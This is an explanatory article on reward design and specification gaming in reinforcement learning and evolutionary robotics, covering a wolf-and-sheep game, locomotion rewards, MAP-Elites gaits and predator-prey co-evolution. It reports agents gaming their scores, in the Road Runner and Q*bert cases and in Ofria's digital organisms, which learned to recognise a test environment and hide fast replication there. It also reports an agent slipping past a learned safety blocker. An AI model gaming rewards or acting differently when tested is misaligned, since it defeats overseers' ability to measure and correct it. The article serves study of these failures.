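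The wolf then stops practising hunting. When it crashes after three seconds, it gets a tenth of the experience of a full round, and hardly any of it near a sheep. If randomness in its policy still made it chase in 1% of rounds, and it caught a sheep in 5% of those chases, it would make 200 chases and 10 catches over 20,000 rounds. The other 190 chases would each score about two points less than a crash, which would discourage chasing even more. The wolf is stuck at a local optimum, because hunting would score better than crashing only after a long period of hunting badly.

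The wolf did eventually learn to catch sheep. Sdust, one of the designers, said in a video on the Chinese site Bilibili that the main problem had been too few training iterations, and that the results began to improve when the team increased the number. ChinAI doesn't explain how the extra training made the wolf stop running into boulders. Perhaps some rounds started with a sheep close by. Catching it would take only a few seconds, so even a clumsy wolf would gain by trying. With the skill it learned from these short chases, it could succeed in slightly longer ones, until chasing was worthwhile from anywhere on the field.

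The designers could also have made crashing early less rewarding. For example, they could have deducted points for the time left in the round when a wolf crashed. A wolf that crashed immediately in a 30-second round would then lose 4 points, one more than for a failed chase. Or they could have let the wolf bounce off the rock and carry on.

A much larger penalty for hitting rocks would be riskier. Suppose the penalty is 10 points, and a clumsy wolf hits a rock in three chases out of ten and catches a sheep in one out of twenty. On average, it would lose 3 points per chase from crashes and gain only 0.5 from catches. It would score better by standing still until time ran out, and again get no practice.

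### Whether the wolf gamed its score

The crash can be seen as a result of unfinished learning, because the designers' scoring did favour hunting. A wolf that catches a sheep in 15 seconds scores 8.5, compared with −1 for a crash. The best policy was therefore the intended one, and according to Sdust, the wolf learned it with more training.

Specification gaming tends to respond differently to further training. ChinAI's account of the wolf also includes an experiment by Charles Ofria, a computer scientist who co-wrote Lehman and colleagues' collection. Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms replicated. His system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there, so they survived the test and replicated quickly outside it. Ofria then randomised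 the test inputs to make the environment harder to recognise. The organisms evolved a new way round the test, speeding up their replication only some of the time so that some of them passed by chance.

The case for calling the wolf's behaviour gaming rests on the early training, when its score presumably rose as it learned to crash, but it caught fewer sheep. That fits Skalse and colleagues' condition for a hackable reward. The scoring also ranked some outcomes in the wrong order. A wolf that chased for 30 seconds and failed scored −3, two points less than one that crashed at the start, although the designers would surely have preferred the chase. If the sheep had been too fast for any wolf to catch, crashing would have been the best policy however long the training lasted.

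The wolf's behaviour is better described as unfinished learning, because it crashed only while it was a poor hunter. But the scoring was partly to blame, since practising lost the wolf more points than giving up. This conclusion also depends on Sdust's account that longer training helped. If the team had changed the penalties at the same time, the improvement would not show that the original scoring was adequate.

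### When even a perfect planner takes the bad exit

An agent that can end an episode for a fixed penalty should do so whenever its expected loss from continuing is larger. The wolf's expected loss was larger because it was unskilled. If the penalty per step is large enough, even an agent with nothing left to learn should end the episode early.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* illustrates this with a grid four squares wide and three high. The top right square is an exit with a reward of +1, and the square below it is an exit with a reward of −1. A wall fills one square in the middle row. Each move subtracts a fixed amount from the agent's total reward. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If it runs into a wall or the edge of the grid, it stays where it is.

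An agent in the square to the left of the −1 exit is one move from the bad exit and two from the good one. If it never slipped, it would score −1 − c at the bad exit and 1 − 2c at the good one, where c is the penalty per move, so the bad exit would be better if c were greater than 2. When we include the slips and solve the equations for all nine ordinary squares, the threshold falls to about 1.65. At that penalty, heading for either exit from this square has an expected score of about −3.09. At any higher penalty, the best policy from every square is to head for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one.

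A very small penalty per move makes the agent extremely cautious. Below about 0.027, the best choice in the same square is to walk into the wall on the left. The agent then stays put until it slips up or down, with no risk of slipping into the −1 exit. If each move instead earns a small reward, the best policy is never to leave the grid.

These policies are optimal, so more training would only make an agent follow them more reliably. The wolf's designers could have caused the same problem with a larger time penalty. A skilled wolf that always took 10 seconds to catch a single sheep would score 10 − 10x, where x is the penalty per second. If x were above 1.1, 11 times the designers' figure, the wolf would score higher by crashing immediately.

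For the same reason, adding a constant to every step's reward can change which policy is best. Adding k per step to an episode of T steps adds kT to the total, so a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones. This matters when the agent can influence when the episode ends. If every episode has the same length, all policies gain or lose the same amount and the best one stays the best.

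Some designers plan for this. *RLupus* (2021) describes agents that learned to play Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify and vote out the werewolves among them. Every agent lost 1 point per day, to encourage quick wins. An agent that died lost 5 points, according to the paper, to prevent a high number of suicides. If death spared an agent the daily penalty, dying would save points only when the game was likely to last more than five more days. Similarly, the wolf lost as many points by crashing as it would have by chasing for 10 seconds.

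In Werewolf, however, a player who dies can still earn the main reward. At the end of a match, the whole winning group received 25 points and the losing group lost 25. A player's death could help its side win, and *RLupus* accepts that dying can be a sensible strategy in some matches. The designers wanted to limit it without ruling it out. The wolf's death, by contrast, ended any chance of catching a sheep.

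### Two Atari agents that died for points

In two Atari games, agents learned to die because they earned more points afterwards. The first is Road Runner, in which a bird collects points along a road while a coyote chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that let itself be killed late in the first level. Losing a life sent it back to replay part of that level, where it could score more easily than in the second.

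The Road Runner agent was gaming the score, since it deliberately lost lives when the designers wanted it to play well. A player good enough to handle the later levels would probably earn more points by moving on, so dying was useful partly because the agent lacked skill, as crashing was for the wolf. But the agent was collecting extra points, while the wolf was only reducing its losses.

Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent these deaths by having a person watch the agent and block fatal moves. They then trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions. This reduced deaths in Road Runner but did not eliminate them, because the agent found situations in which the second program failed to block fatal moves.

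The other game is Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while enemies give chase. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolutionary algorithm to train agents to play it. One agent waited until an enemy was beside it and then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life but earned enough points for the kill to gain an extra one, so it could keep repeating the trick.

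Greater skill at hopping between cubes would not remove this incentive, because each death earned back the lost life. The algorithm also found a higher-scoring behaviour. Another agent finished the first level and then hopped about seemingly at random, which triggered a bug. The game did not move on to the next level, the cubes started blinking, and the agent collected close to a million points before time ran out. Better optimisation led the wolf to hunt, but in Q*bert it led from one exploit to a higher-scoring one.

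Many Atari researchers treat the loss of a life as the end of the episode during training. The agent then gets no credit for anything it earns in its next life, which would remove the Road Runner agent's reason to die. This rule deters dying only when the agent expects to gain points by continuing. It was part of the wolf's problem, because a wolf that expected to keep losing points to the time penalty could stop the loss by crashing and ending the round.

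### The wolf as a parable of overwork

In posts on the social network Weibo that ChinAI translates, most people who shared the story recognised their own burnout in the wolf and were not interested in reward design. One wrote that the experiment showed why so many young people were no longer willing to work hard. Another compared the wolves to temporary workers who lose their youth with every second. The sheep stood for promotions, bonuses and an enviable marriage, all permanently out of reach. Running into the rock was *tangping*, or "lying flat", a popular term for refusing overtime and opting out of an overly competitive society. Others questioned how the designers had set up the rewards.

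The comparison fits the wolf's early situation. When the chance of success is low and every second loses points, stopping early can be the better choice. But with more practice, the wolf learned to catch the sheep. ChinAI's brief mention of the story in March had left out that ending.

The wolf ran into the boulder because that action had scored better on average. It began each round afresh, and earlier rounds affected it only through the changes the algorithm had made to its policy. It was therefore not worn down by failure in the way a person with burnout is, who remembers years of effort and feels tired.

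Hitting the rock is also a poor match for lying flat, because a worker who refuses overtime goes on living and time keeps passing. The closest equivalent would be for the wolf to lie down in the field and ignore the sheep. In a 30-second round, it would lose 3 points, the same as in a failed chase, and have almost no chance of catching a sheep.

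## Simulated robots that run upside down or walk on their elbows

The wolf lost points every second and learned to end its rounds early. Simulated walkers, by contrast, usually get a bonus for every step they stay upright, which can teach them to stand still.

Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, the documentation of a standard test for learning algorithms, gives a typical formula. A simulated figure with two arms and two legs has to walk forward as fast as it can. At each step it earns

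r = 5 + 1.25v − 0.1‖a‖² − c,

where v is its forward speed in metres per second, ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of its 17 motor commands, and c is a small penalty for hard contacts. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds, but ends early if the centre of the torso drops below one metre, which counts as a fall.

Ending an episode when the agent falls avoids wasting training time. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) points out that without this rule, most of the early training data would show a character struggling on the ground. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) compared training with and without the rule on three simulated bodies. Two algorithms learned to move around when episodes ended at a fall, but neither did when episodes continued after one.

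The rule also deters falling, but only if the agent would have gained reward by staying up. If its penalties outweigh its rewards, falling stops the loss, as crashing did for the wolf. *HuMBLE* (2026), which uses human motion to train locomotion, includes a constant survival reward partly to keep the total reward positive.

### When standing still pays

The table shows the reward that four behaviours would get under different bonuses. The rewards use Gymnasium's weight of 1.25 for speed and leave out the small penalties. The speeds and times are invented.

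| Bonus per step | Stand still for 1,000 steps | Lunge at 2 m/s, fall after 40 steps | Walk unsteadily at 1 m/s, fall after 200 steps | Walk steadily at 1 m/s for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 250 | 1,250 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 108 | 290 | 1,450 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 300 | 1,250 | 6,250 |

With no bonus, lunging scores better than standing, so a humanoid early in training may learn only to fall forward. With a bonus of 0.2, standing beats lunging and unsteady walking beats both. With Gymnasium's bonus of 5, standing earns four times as much as unsteady walking, and a humanoid walking at 1 m/s would have to stay up for 800 steps to match standing. Steady walking scores highest in every row, so a humanoid that stands still is at a local optimum, not gaming the score.

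*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) describes an algorithm that makes random changes to a policy and moves it towards the changes that scored best. With a bonus for every step survived without falling, it produced humanoids that stood still for a thousand steps. Mania, Guy and Recht got humanoids that walked by subtracting the bonus during training, and they restored it for the final tests. They suspect that the bonus was meant for policies that choose their actions partly at random, which cannot keep still anyway.

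The bonus had also distorted comparisons between algorithms. Researchers often count how many episodes an algorithm needs to reach a set score. One group had set that score at 2,500 for the humanoid, which can get 5,000 without taking a step. Mania and colleagues set it at 6,000. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* reported the same standing humanoids in 2022 and also removed the bonus.

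Removing the bonus does not always help. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a two-legged walker ten times with each of three bonuses (0, 1 and 5) and tested all the policies without a bonus. The walkers trained with a bonus of 1 did best by a wide margin. Those trained with no bonus tended to fall forward, and those trained with a bonus of 5 balanced without stepping. The walkers in *Safe Exploration* did learn without a bonus, using the same learning algorithm in a different simulator. The best size for the bonus therefore seems to depend on the details of the simulated body and its physics.

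Standing still becomes very easy to learn if the policy chooses a target angle for each joint instead of a force, because one fixed set of angles can hold the body upright. Reda and colleagues overcame this by first starting their walker's episodes in a wider range of poses, then returning to the usual starting position once it had a basic gait.

### The cheetah on its back

The Half-Cheetah, the two-dimensional figure that cartwheeled in an earlier example, gets no bonus for staying upright. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* defines the reward as forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared motor commands. Falling does not end the episode, which always lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds. The figure therefore earns as much for each metre it covers on its back as on its feet.

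Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, shows a video of a cheetah that learned to travel on its back. He offers a "best guess" at how this happened. During early random movements, falling forward earned more reward than standing still, so the policy learned to fall forward every time. It then learned to turn the fall into a flip with one large push, which carried it a little further. Once it was flipping in every episode, learning to move on its back was probably easier than learning to get up and run.

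An example with invented numbers shows why the habit would last. Suppose the cheetah flips within the first second of a 50-second episode and then slides on its back at 2 m/s. It spends at least 49 seconds on its back, so nearly all its practice improves the slide. If it happened to stay on its feet in one episode, it would have almost no skill at running upright and might manage 0.5 m/s. It would earn about 500 points instead of about 2,000, so the algorithm would make it less likely to stay upright, just as it made the wolf less likely to chase.

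*GEP-PG* (2018) notes that a cheetah running too fast may fall, so its score can drop suddenly when its gait is close to the best possible. A cheetah that is already on its back can speed up without this risk.

Irpan attributes this case to a poor local optimum rather than to specification gaming, which he considers the exception. He is right if running upright is faster, and it almost certainly is, because tuned agents that ran normally have averaged about 10 m/s. A designer who cared about posture as well as speed would have more reason to call it gaming, because the reward formula does not include posture.

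*When to Ask for Help* (2022) labels the cheetah's state irreversible once its body has tipped more than 120 degrees, and the agent can request a reset that puts the cheetah back on its feet. *FlowOpt Policy* (2026) instead adds two penalties to the score, one for flipping and one for letting the torso drop too low.

### Why the same program learns different gaits

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In reinforcement learning it usually determines the policy's first weights, the exact starting positions and the random variations in the agent's actions. So two runs with different seeds collect different early experience even if everything else is the same.

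The effect can begin before the agent has learned anything. Irpan describes a simulated arm whose initial weights happened to make it apply nearly full force at every joint. The arm spun rapidly, and slowing it down would have taken several well-chosen actions in a row, so it never learned to reach its target.

Luck also plays a part when every run starts from the same weights. Mania and colleagues started every policy with all its weights at zero and trained each body with 100 random seeds. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg, some walked backwards and some moved in a swirling motion. At first, these runs differed only in the random changes the algorithm tried and in small variations in the simulation. Each update built on the policy that earlier updates had produced, so a humanoid that first made progress by hopping went on to refine its hop.

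Most of these gaits satisfied the formula, which rewards movement in one direction but does not specify which way the humanoid faces or require it to walk like a person. The gaits appeared on seeds that trained more slowly, which suggests that they were local optima.

*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) trained agents with 40 seeds per task. On a walking task, several agents had not improved after 500 episodes, and most of those still had not improved after 1,000.

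Small experiments are unreliable because results can vary widely with the random seed. Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a Half-Cheetah ten times with identical settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and found a statistically significant difference between the groups' average learning curves, as if the runs came from different algorithms. A researcher who tests a new reward term on five seeds may therefore mistake random variation for an effect of that term.

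### Obstacle courses and flailing arms

Designers often respond to an odd gait by adding terms to the reward. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, instead kept the reward simple and made the terrain more difficult. They suspected that many odd gaits work only in the exact conditions of training, so varied terrain should favour more robust ones.

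The researchers trained a two-legged walker confined to a vertical plane, a four-legged robot, and a humanoid with 21 powered joints. The courses had hurdles, gaps, hills, walls to walk round and platforms to jump on or duck under. The program generated a new course for every episode, and the agents could sense the height of the ground several metres ahead.

The humanoid's reward at each step was

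r = min(v, 4) − 0.005(v² + w²) − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖² + 0.02,

where v is its forward speed, w its sideways speed, y its distance from the middle of the track and ‖u‖² the sum of its squared motor commands. The last term is the bonus for staying up. It is worth as much as 0.02 m/s of speed, whereas Gymnasium's bonus is worth as much as 4 m/s, so standing still had little appeal.

The agents learned to jump and crouch, although no reward term was specific to either. Across random seeds, the planar walker consistently cleared hurdles nearly as tall as itself. It learned faster on courses where the hurdles rose gradually than on courses that mixed high and low ones. An agent has to clear an obstacle by accident before it can learn from its success, and it almost never clears a tall hurdle that way.

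The humanoids were much less consistent. In the video that DeepMind released with the paper, they run with their arms flailing, often high above their shoulders. Training did not remove this because the reward formula barely penalises it. If each motor command runs from −1 to 1, driving three arm joints at full force lowers the reward by 0.06 per step, as much as running 0.06 m/s slower. The speed reward also stops rising at 4 m/s, so once a humanoid reaches that speed, a more efficient arm swing would only reduce the small penalty for effort. The flailing may also have helped some of them to balance.

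Heess and colleagues found that some differences between humanoids went with differences in score, which suggests local optima. They regard the differences that didn't go with score as alternative solutions. None of the humanoids could have run on its back, because an episode ended when the head came too close to the feet in one version, or to the ground in another. A scoring penalty served the same purpose for the planar walker, which lost 10 points for each time step its torso was less than 0.3 metres above its feet. It would have had to run 1 m/s faster to make up for that.

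Researchers tested whether harder ground produced more robust gaits by training walkers and four-legged robots either on flat ground or on hurdles. They then changed the friction, the slope, the strength of the motors or the surface, without letting the agents sense the change. The agents trained on hurdles tended to do better, with a clear advantage in some conditions and little in others. The comparison used representative policies, not every seed, so part of the difference could be luck. It also can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of variety, because the hurdle courses were both harder and more varied.

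Later work has kept this approach. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), thousands of simulated four-legged robots practised at once on slopes, stairs and rough ground. A robot that walked off the edge of its patch of terrain moved up to a harder level. *Learning Visuo-Motor Behaviours for Robot Locomotion Over Difficult Terrain* (2023) reports that a policy trained this way for 20 minutes climbed real stairs.

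### A gait that uses no feet

Another robot ended up on its back because its designers had asked for something they thought was impossible. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after it was damaged. They generated many different gaits in simulation beforehand, so that the robot could try some of them when its usual one stopped working.

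An evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites sorted gaits by the share of time each of the robot's six feet spent on the ground. With five levels for each foot, from 0% to 100%, there were 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The algorithm searched for the fastest gait for each combination and found one for about 13,000 of them.

One combination required all six feet to be off the ground all the time. The team expected the algorithm to find no gait for it, but it found one. Lehman and colleagues report that the video showed the simulated robot flipping over and walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The program did not score the first few tenths of a second, so the feet could touch the ground before the flip. Sims had left out the start of his test to stop creatures from benefiting from a fall, but here a similar rule gave the robot time to fall into position.

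Lehman and colleagues class elbow-walking as a valid solution. The team had asked for the fastest gait with no foot contact, and elbow-walking met that request. It also added to the variety of gaits they wanted. The elbow-walker did not have to be faster than a robot on its feet, because MAP-Elites compared it only with other gaits that had no foot contact. Irpan's cheetah was supposed to find the fastest gait of any kind, so its slide was a poor solution.

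The elbow gait exposes a weakness in how the team described gaits. They used foot contact as a proxy for how much each leg is used, but a robot on its elbows works its legs hard while its feet never touch the ground. If the robot lost a leg, it might try elbow-walking because that gait is recorded as hardly using the missing leg. This would do little harm, because the robot tests each candidate gait and, when one fails, lowers its estimates of how well similar gaits will work. With this method, a real robot with damaged or missing legs recovered speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 m/s, usually in about a minute. A standard hand-designed gait reached about 0.04 m/s with the same damage.

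### What designers score now

Current software for training robots includes ready-made reward terms. The table draws on the documentation of mujocolab and MotrixLab's *3D Humanoid Robot*, and on osrbot's *Design Notes*, from a small robot project. The right-hand column lists behaviour that each kind of term discourages.

| Term | Behaviour it counts against |
|---|---|
| Reward for an upright torso at a steady height | Crawling, or running on the back |
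| Reward for matching a commanded speed | Lunging, or gaining extreme speed from simulator faults |
| Reward for facing the direction of travel | Walking backwards |
| Penalties for turning and sideways drift | Spinning and swirling gaits |
| Rewards for alternating legs and lifting the feet, penalty for asymmetry | Hopping on one leg, limping, shuffling |
| Reward for staying near a normal posture | Flailing arms |
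| Penalties for abrupt commands and for power | Trembling and wasted effort |
| Penalty for stalling | Standing still to collect the other rewards |

Rewarding a humanoid for staying upright can bring back the problem of it standing still. In osrbot's formula, the weights for staying alive, upright and at the right height add up to 3.1. If each term can reach 1, a motionless robot earns 3.1 per step. The two terms for moving forward have a combined weight of 10.8, so walking earns far more reward once the robot can do it.

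The reward term for matching a commanded speed can have the same effect. It often takes the form exp(−e²/σ²), where e is the error in speed and σ sets how much error the designer tolerates. If the command is 1 m/s and σ is 1 m/s, a robot that stands still gets 37% of the maximum reward for this term. If σ is 0.5 m/s, it gets 2%. But a small σ gives a robot early in training almost no extra reward for a slight improvement, which limits how strict designers can make the term.

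MotrixLab multiplies its humanoid's heading and posture rewards together, as Floreano and Mondada did with the three factors of Khepera's score, so a humanoid can't make up for facing the wrong way by keeping its pelvis level. MotrixLab's *Half-Cheetah Robot* task adds a posture reward to the speed reward. Gymnasium's version still has no posture reward.

Another remedy for odd gaits is to give the agent a movement to copy. In its final stage of training, *HuMBLE* rewards the agent for following a reference motion in some simulated environments and for following commands in the others. The environments with commands also include the survival reward and terms that regularise the agent's movement. A reference motion can specify what the arms should do without a separate penalty for every way of flailing them.

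Even the standard formulas have had bugs. According to Gymnasium's list of changes, earlier versions of the humanoid task gave the bonus of 5 at every step, even after the humanoid had fallen. By default, the episode ended when it fell, which limited the effect. But a researcher who switched that rule off would have rewarded the humanoid for lying on the floor. In one version, another bug meant the penalty for hard contacts was always zero.

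### Rewards written by language models

Choosing and weighting so many terms is slow, and researchers have begun to use language models to do it. In 2023 Ma, Liang and colleagues presented *Eureka*, a system in which GPT-4 writes the reward as program code. GPT-4 proposes a batch of formulas based on a task description and the simulator's source code. The system trains a policy with each formula and measures how well it performs. GPT-4 then revises the best formula using the results, which include how each term changed during training. *Eureka*'s rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

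People still have to supply the measure used to pick the winner. For the running humanoid, this was forward speed, which does not capture how it runs. When people watched the humanoid and described what they wanted changed, the system produced a slower, steadier gait that most raters preferred. A 2024 successor, *DrEureka*, wrote rewards for real robots and added safety instructions to the prompt, since a gait that scores well in simulation can be too violent for real motors.

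Language models also write rewards that agents can game, as the oscillating robots in *Debate2Create* did.

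## Pursuers and evaders that evolve against each other

In a chase between two learning agents, each agent is the other's main obstacle, and unlike a hurdle or pothole, this obstacle changes in response to the agent facing it. When researchers train the agents with an evolutionary algorithm, they call this co-evolution. Two populations, such as predators and prey, evolve side by side, and each individual's score depends on the opponents it meets.

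The wolf at first caught sheep too rarely to learn from its catches, and co-evolution can help with this problem. Nolfi and Floreano, in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), point out that if a population of random predators faces one expert prey, every predator scores zero, so selection cannot favour any of them over the others. If the prey are beginners too, a few predators will catch a few of them. The task then becomes harder only as the prey improve. Biologists call this kind of escalation an arms race.

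The drawback of evolving pursuers and evaders against each other is that the score no longer measures skill. A predator that catches more prey than its ancestors did may be a better hunter, or its prey may be worse at escaping.

### How a score can rise without progress

Suppose each player in a game of tag uses one of three strategies. The table gives invented figures for the percentage of the time that a player using the row's strategy avoids being "it" against a player using the column's strategy.

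| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

In a population where everyone plays A, the average score is 50%. A mutant that plays C scores 80%, so its descendants spread until everyone plays C and the average is 50% again. Then a mutant that plays B scores 80% and takes over, and after that a mutant that plays A does the same. After three takeovers, each of which looked like a big improvement, the population is back where it started.

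Suppose a mutant finds a strategy D that scores 60% against each of the other three. D is a real improvement, but once everyone plays it, the average score is still 50%. The average therefore doesn't show whether a population is improving or cycling through the same strategies.

With separate populations, a rising score can also be misleading. If the prey lose the ability to dodge, perhaps because recent predators were easy to outrun, predators that have not changed will catch more of them. The general problem is called the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who runs constantly but gets nowhere because the landscape moves with her.

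### Tag against a known best player

Reynolds, in *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* (1994), could check for real progress because his game was simple enough that he could write down the best strategy. Two simulated vehicles move at constant speed on an empty plane and can turn by any angle at each step. When the vehicle that is "it" comes within one vehicle length of the other, they swap roles. A player's score is the share of the game's 25 steps that it spends not being "it". The best strategy is to steer straight at the opponent when "it" and straight away from the opponent otherwise.

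Reynolds evolved the steering programs with genetic programming, as he had done for his corridor followers. Each program received its opponent's relative position and which player was "it". He scored each new program by having it play four games against each of six opponents chosen at random from the population. John Koza had earlier evolved pursuers and evaders by scoring them against an optimal player. Reynolds used an optimal player only to measure progress, so it did not affect which programs reproduced.

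Most of the first programs wandered aimlessly. Some never turned, which was poor for chasing but worked perfectly for fleeing an opponent that started behind them. Reynolds estimated that never turning worked between a quarter and half of the time, and these programs multiplied. The most effective pursuers either drove in loops, which covered more ground and made a chance tag more likely, or moved slowly and clumsily towards their target. Both kinds survived because so many evaders were incompetent. The programs had not finished learning, and they improved under the same score.

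In one run both vehicles had the same speed, so a pursuer could never close the gap on an evader that drove directly away from it. A short piece of evolved code achieved this by turning the evader max(0, y) revolutions, where y is how far ahead of the evader the pursuer is. If the pursuer is behind, y is negative and the evader drives straight on. If the pursuer is 2.3 units ahead, the evader turns 2.3 revolutions, which leaves it 108 degrees from its old heading. In effect, the evader turns at random until the pursuer is behind it, then flees.

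Later evaders in this run flipped about until the pursuer came close and only then fled efficiently. The simulation did not model energy and the score did not reward conserving it, so the evaders were not saving their strength, although they looked as if they were. Because pursuer and evader had equal speeds, an evader's movements made no difference while the pursuer was far away, and so there was no selection against the flipping.

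In another run, Reynolds made the pursuer 25% faster. At the start, the optimal player avoided being "it" 93% of the time against the evolving population. After 22,000 new programs, the equivalent of 22 generations, that share had fallen to about 60%, and it later drifted down to between 55% and 60%. One of the best programs at the end of the run scored an almost even 49.3% over 100 games against the optimal player. The optimal player never changed, so its falling score shows that the evolved programs improved.

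Even these skilled programs steered well only in some positions. The pursuer steered almost perfectly when its opponent was ahead, and the evader when its opponent was behind. When the opponent was on the other side, each program simply turned round. After a step or two, the opponent was back in the region where the program steered well, so better responses elsewhere would hardly have raised its score. Many games ended with a rapid exchange of tags, as each new pursuer turned round and tagged its opponent back in one step. Optimal players also did this, because the rules allowed it.

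Tag has a best strategy, against which no strategy can average more than 50%, and this helps explain the steady progress. Once a population reached that strategy, selection would not favour moving away from it. The table contains no such strategy. Progress in tag was still not guaranteed, though. In a third run, which allowed longer programs and let code for chasing and fleeing mix, the population approached the optimal player more slowly. Some of its pursuers did well against bad evaders but could never have caught a good one. Reynolds made only seven runs and varied several settings between them, so his results don't show which setting was responsible.

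### Creatures that follow a light and fight over a cube

Karl Sims, whose virtual creatures fell over instead of walking, also evolved some that could follow a light. Their sensors measured the light's direction as three coordinates relative to the body part they were on. He averaged each creature's speed toward the light over several trials with the light in different places. Some creatures reached the light from every starting direction he tried, while others failed to turn when it was in certain positions. Some swimmers steered with fins, and others changed the angle of their paddles. Sims could lead a good follower along any path by moving the light.

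Reversing the sign of the sensor signals turns a creature that follows a light into one that flees it. If the light is in the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the altered sensors give (−0.6, −0.8, 0), so the creature steers away from the light. A follower that can't turn towards a light behind it will, after the change, fail to turn away from a light in front of it.

The light did not learn, so these creatures faced a fixed task. In a second project in 1994, Sims put two creatures on opposite sides of a cube and gave them eight simulated seconds to gain control of it. The first creature's score was

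f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the two creatures' final distances from the centre of the cube. The second creature's score swaps the two distances. If the first ends 1 unit away and the second 3 units away, they score 1.5 and 0.5. If both learn to get twice as close, they still score 1.5 and 0.5. The two scores always average 1, so they can't show whether the creatures are getting better at reaching the cube.

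The formula also rewarded a creature for pushing its opponent away, as Sims intended. If both creatures touched the cube, the win went to the one that surrounded it more. To keep tall creatures from simply falling onto the cube, he again let each creature settle first, and he started it behind a plane that sloped up and away from the cube, so a taller body had to start further back. Some creatures still reached out while falling forward and landed on top of the cube.

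If all 300 creatures in a population fought each other, each generation would need 44,850 contests. Sims mostly had every creature fight only the previous generation's best, which takes 299. Creatures in the same generation could be compared fairly because they faced the same opponent, but that opponent could change suddenly when a champion with a different strategy took over. In most runs, Sims used two species that bred separately and fought only each other.

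Some species took many generations to reach the cube, while others had a fairly successful method within 10 or 20. Creatures crawled, rolled, walked or stretched out an arm to get there. When both species could reach the cube, they began to evolve responses to each other. Some pushed the opponent away, some covered the cube, and others knocked it aside and followed it. Some of these counter-strategies were defeated within a few generations by a minor change to the original strategy. Others beat the original strategy permanently, so the losing species had to evolve a different one. The lead changed hands many times in some runs, but in one run a species succeeded early and the other never challenged it.

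Sims later collected the best creatures from many runs and played them against each other. The overall winner batted the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other. It almost tied with an arm-like creature that pushed the cube and then followed it using its light sensors. A larger creature could walk away with the cube and beat some opponents by a wide margin, but it tended to lose to faster ones.

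Most of the creatures moved much the same way whatever the opponent did. One crab-like creature walked well but continued blindly past the cube and over its opponent. Sims suggested that it was easier for a species to adapt over generations than for an individual to evolve the ability to adapt during a contest. With only one or two opposing species, a fixed routine that suited the current opponent was good enough. He thought that contests among many species might reward more flexible behaviour.

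### Testing each generation against its past

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, at the University of Sussex, looked for a way to detect progress when nobody knows the best strategy. Miller and Cliff (1994) described pursuit and evasion as one of the most common and challenging arms races in nature and argued for studying it in evolutionary simulations. They were also interested in protean behaviour, unpredictable movement that helps an animal escape. The payoff table shows why unpredictability can help. A player that always uses A loses to C, but one that chooses among A, B and C at random averages 50% against each.

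In Cliff and Miller's simulations, robots on a flat surface evolved their controllers and the layout of their eyes. To measure progress, the researchers saved the best individual from every generation and, after the run, tested each one against the best opponents from all earlier generations. They called this "Current Individual versus Ancestral Opponents", or CIAO, and displayed the results as a grid of shaded cells.

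Each pursuer beats all earlier evaders in a run with steady progress, but a run that cycles should produce stripes in the grid. For example, a generation that plays A in the table would beat ancestors that played B and lose to those that played C, no matter how many generations separate them.

Some of Cliff and Miller's agents could pursue or evade opponents from about a hundred generations earlier. Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada describe this work in *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*. They add that it proved harder than expected and that not every run produced successful pursuers and evaders.

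Nolfi and Floreano extended the test to opponents from later generations and called it the Master Tournament. A run of 100 generations requires 10,000 contests. If there has been an arms race, the robot from the later generation should win nearly every time, whether it is predator or prey. The results also help a designer choose which robot to keep, since the best one may have appeared long before the end of the run.

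Both tests compare a robot only with opponents from its own run. A predator can beat every prey in that run and still lose to one from another run that uses a strategy the predator has never faced.

### Khepera as predator and prey

Floreano and his colleagues ran their chases with two Khepera robots, the small wheeled machines that had learned to drive round a corridor. The predator's camera had a 36-degree field of view. The prey had no camera but could drive twice as fast. It carried a black marker that the predator could see against the white walls of the 47 by 47 cm arena. Both robots' infrared sensors detected walls from about 3 cm away, but detected the other robot from only about 1 cm because it reflected less light.

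The prey therefore had very little warning. In the simulated version of the experiment, the prey's top speed was 160 mm/s and the predator's was 80 mm/s. At that speed, a predator covers the last centimetre in an eighth of a second. The physical robots' controllers updated about 15 times a second, so a stationary prey would have about two updates in which to react.

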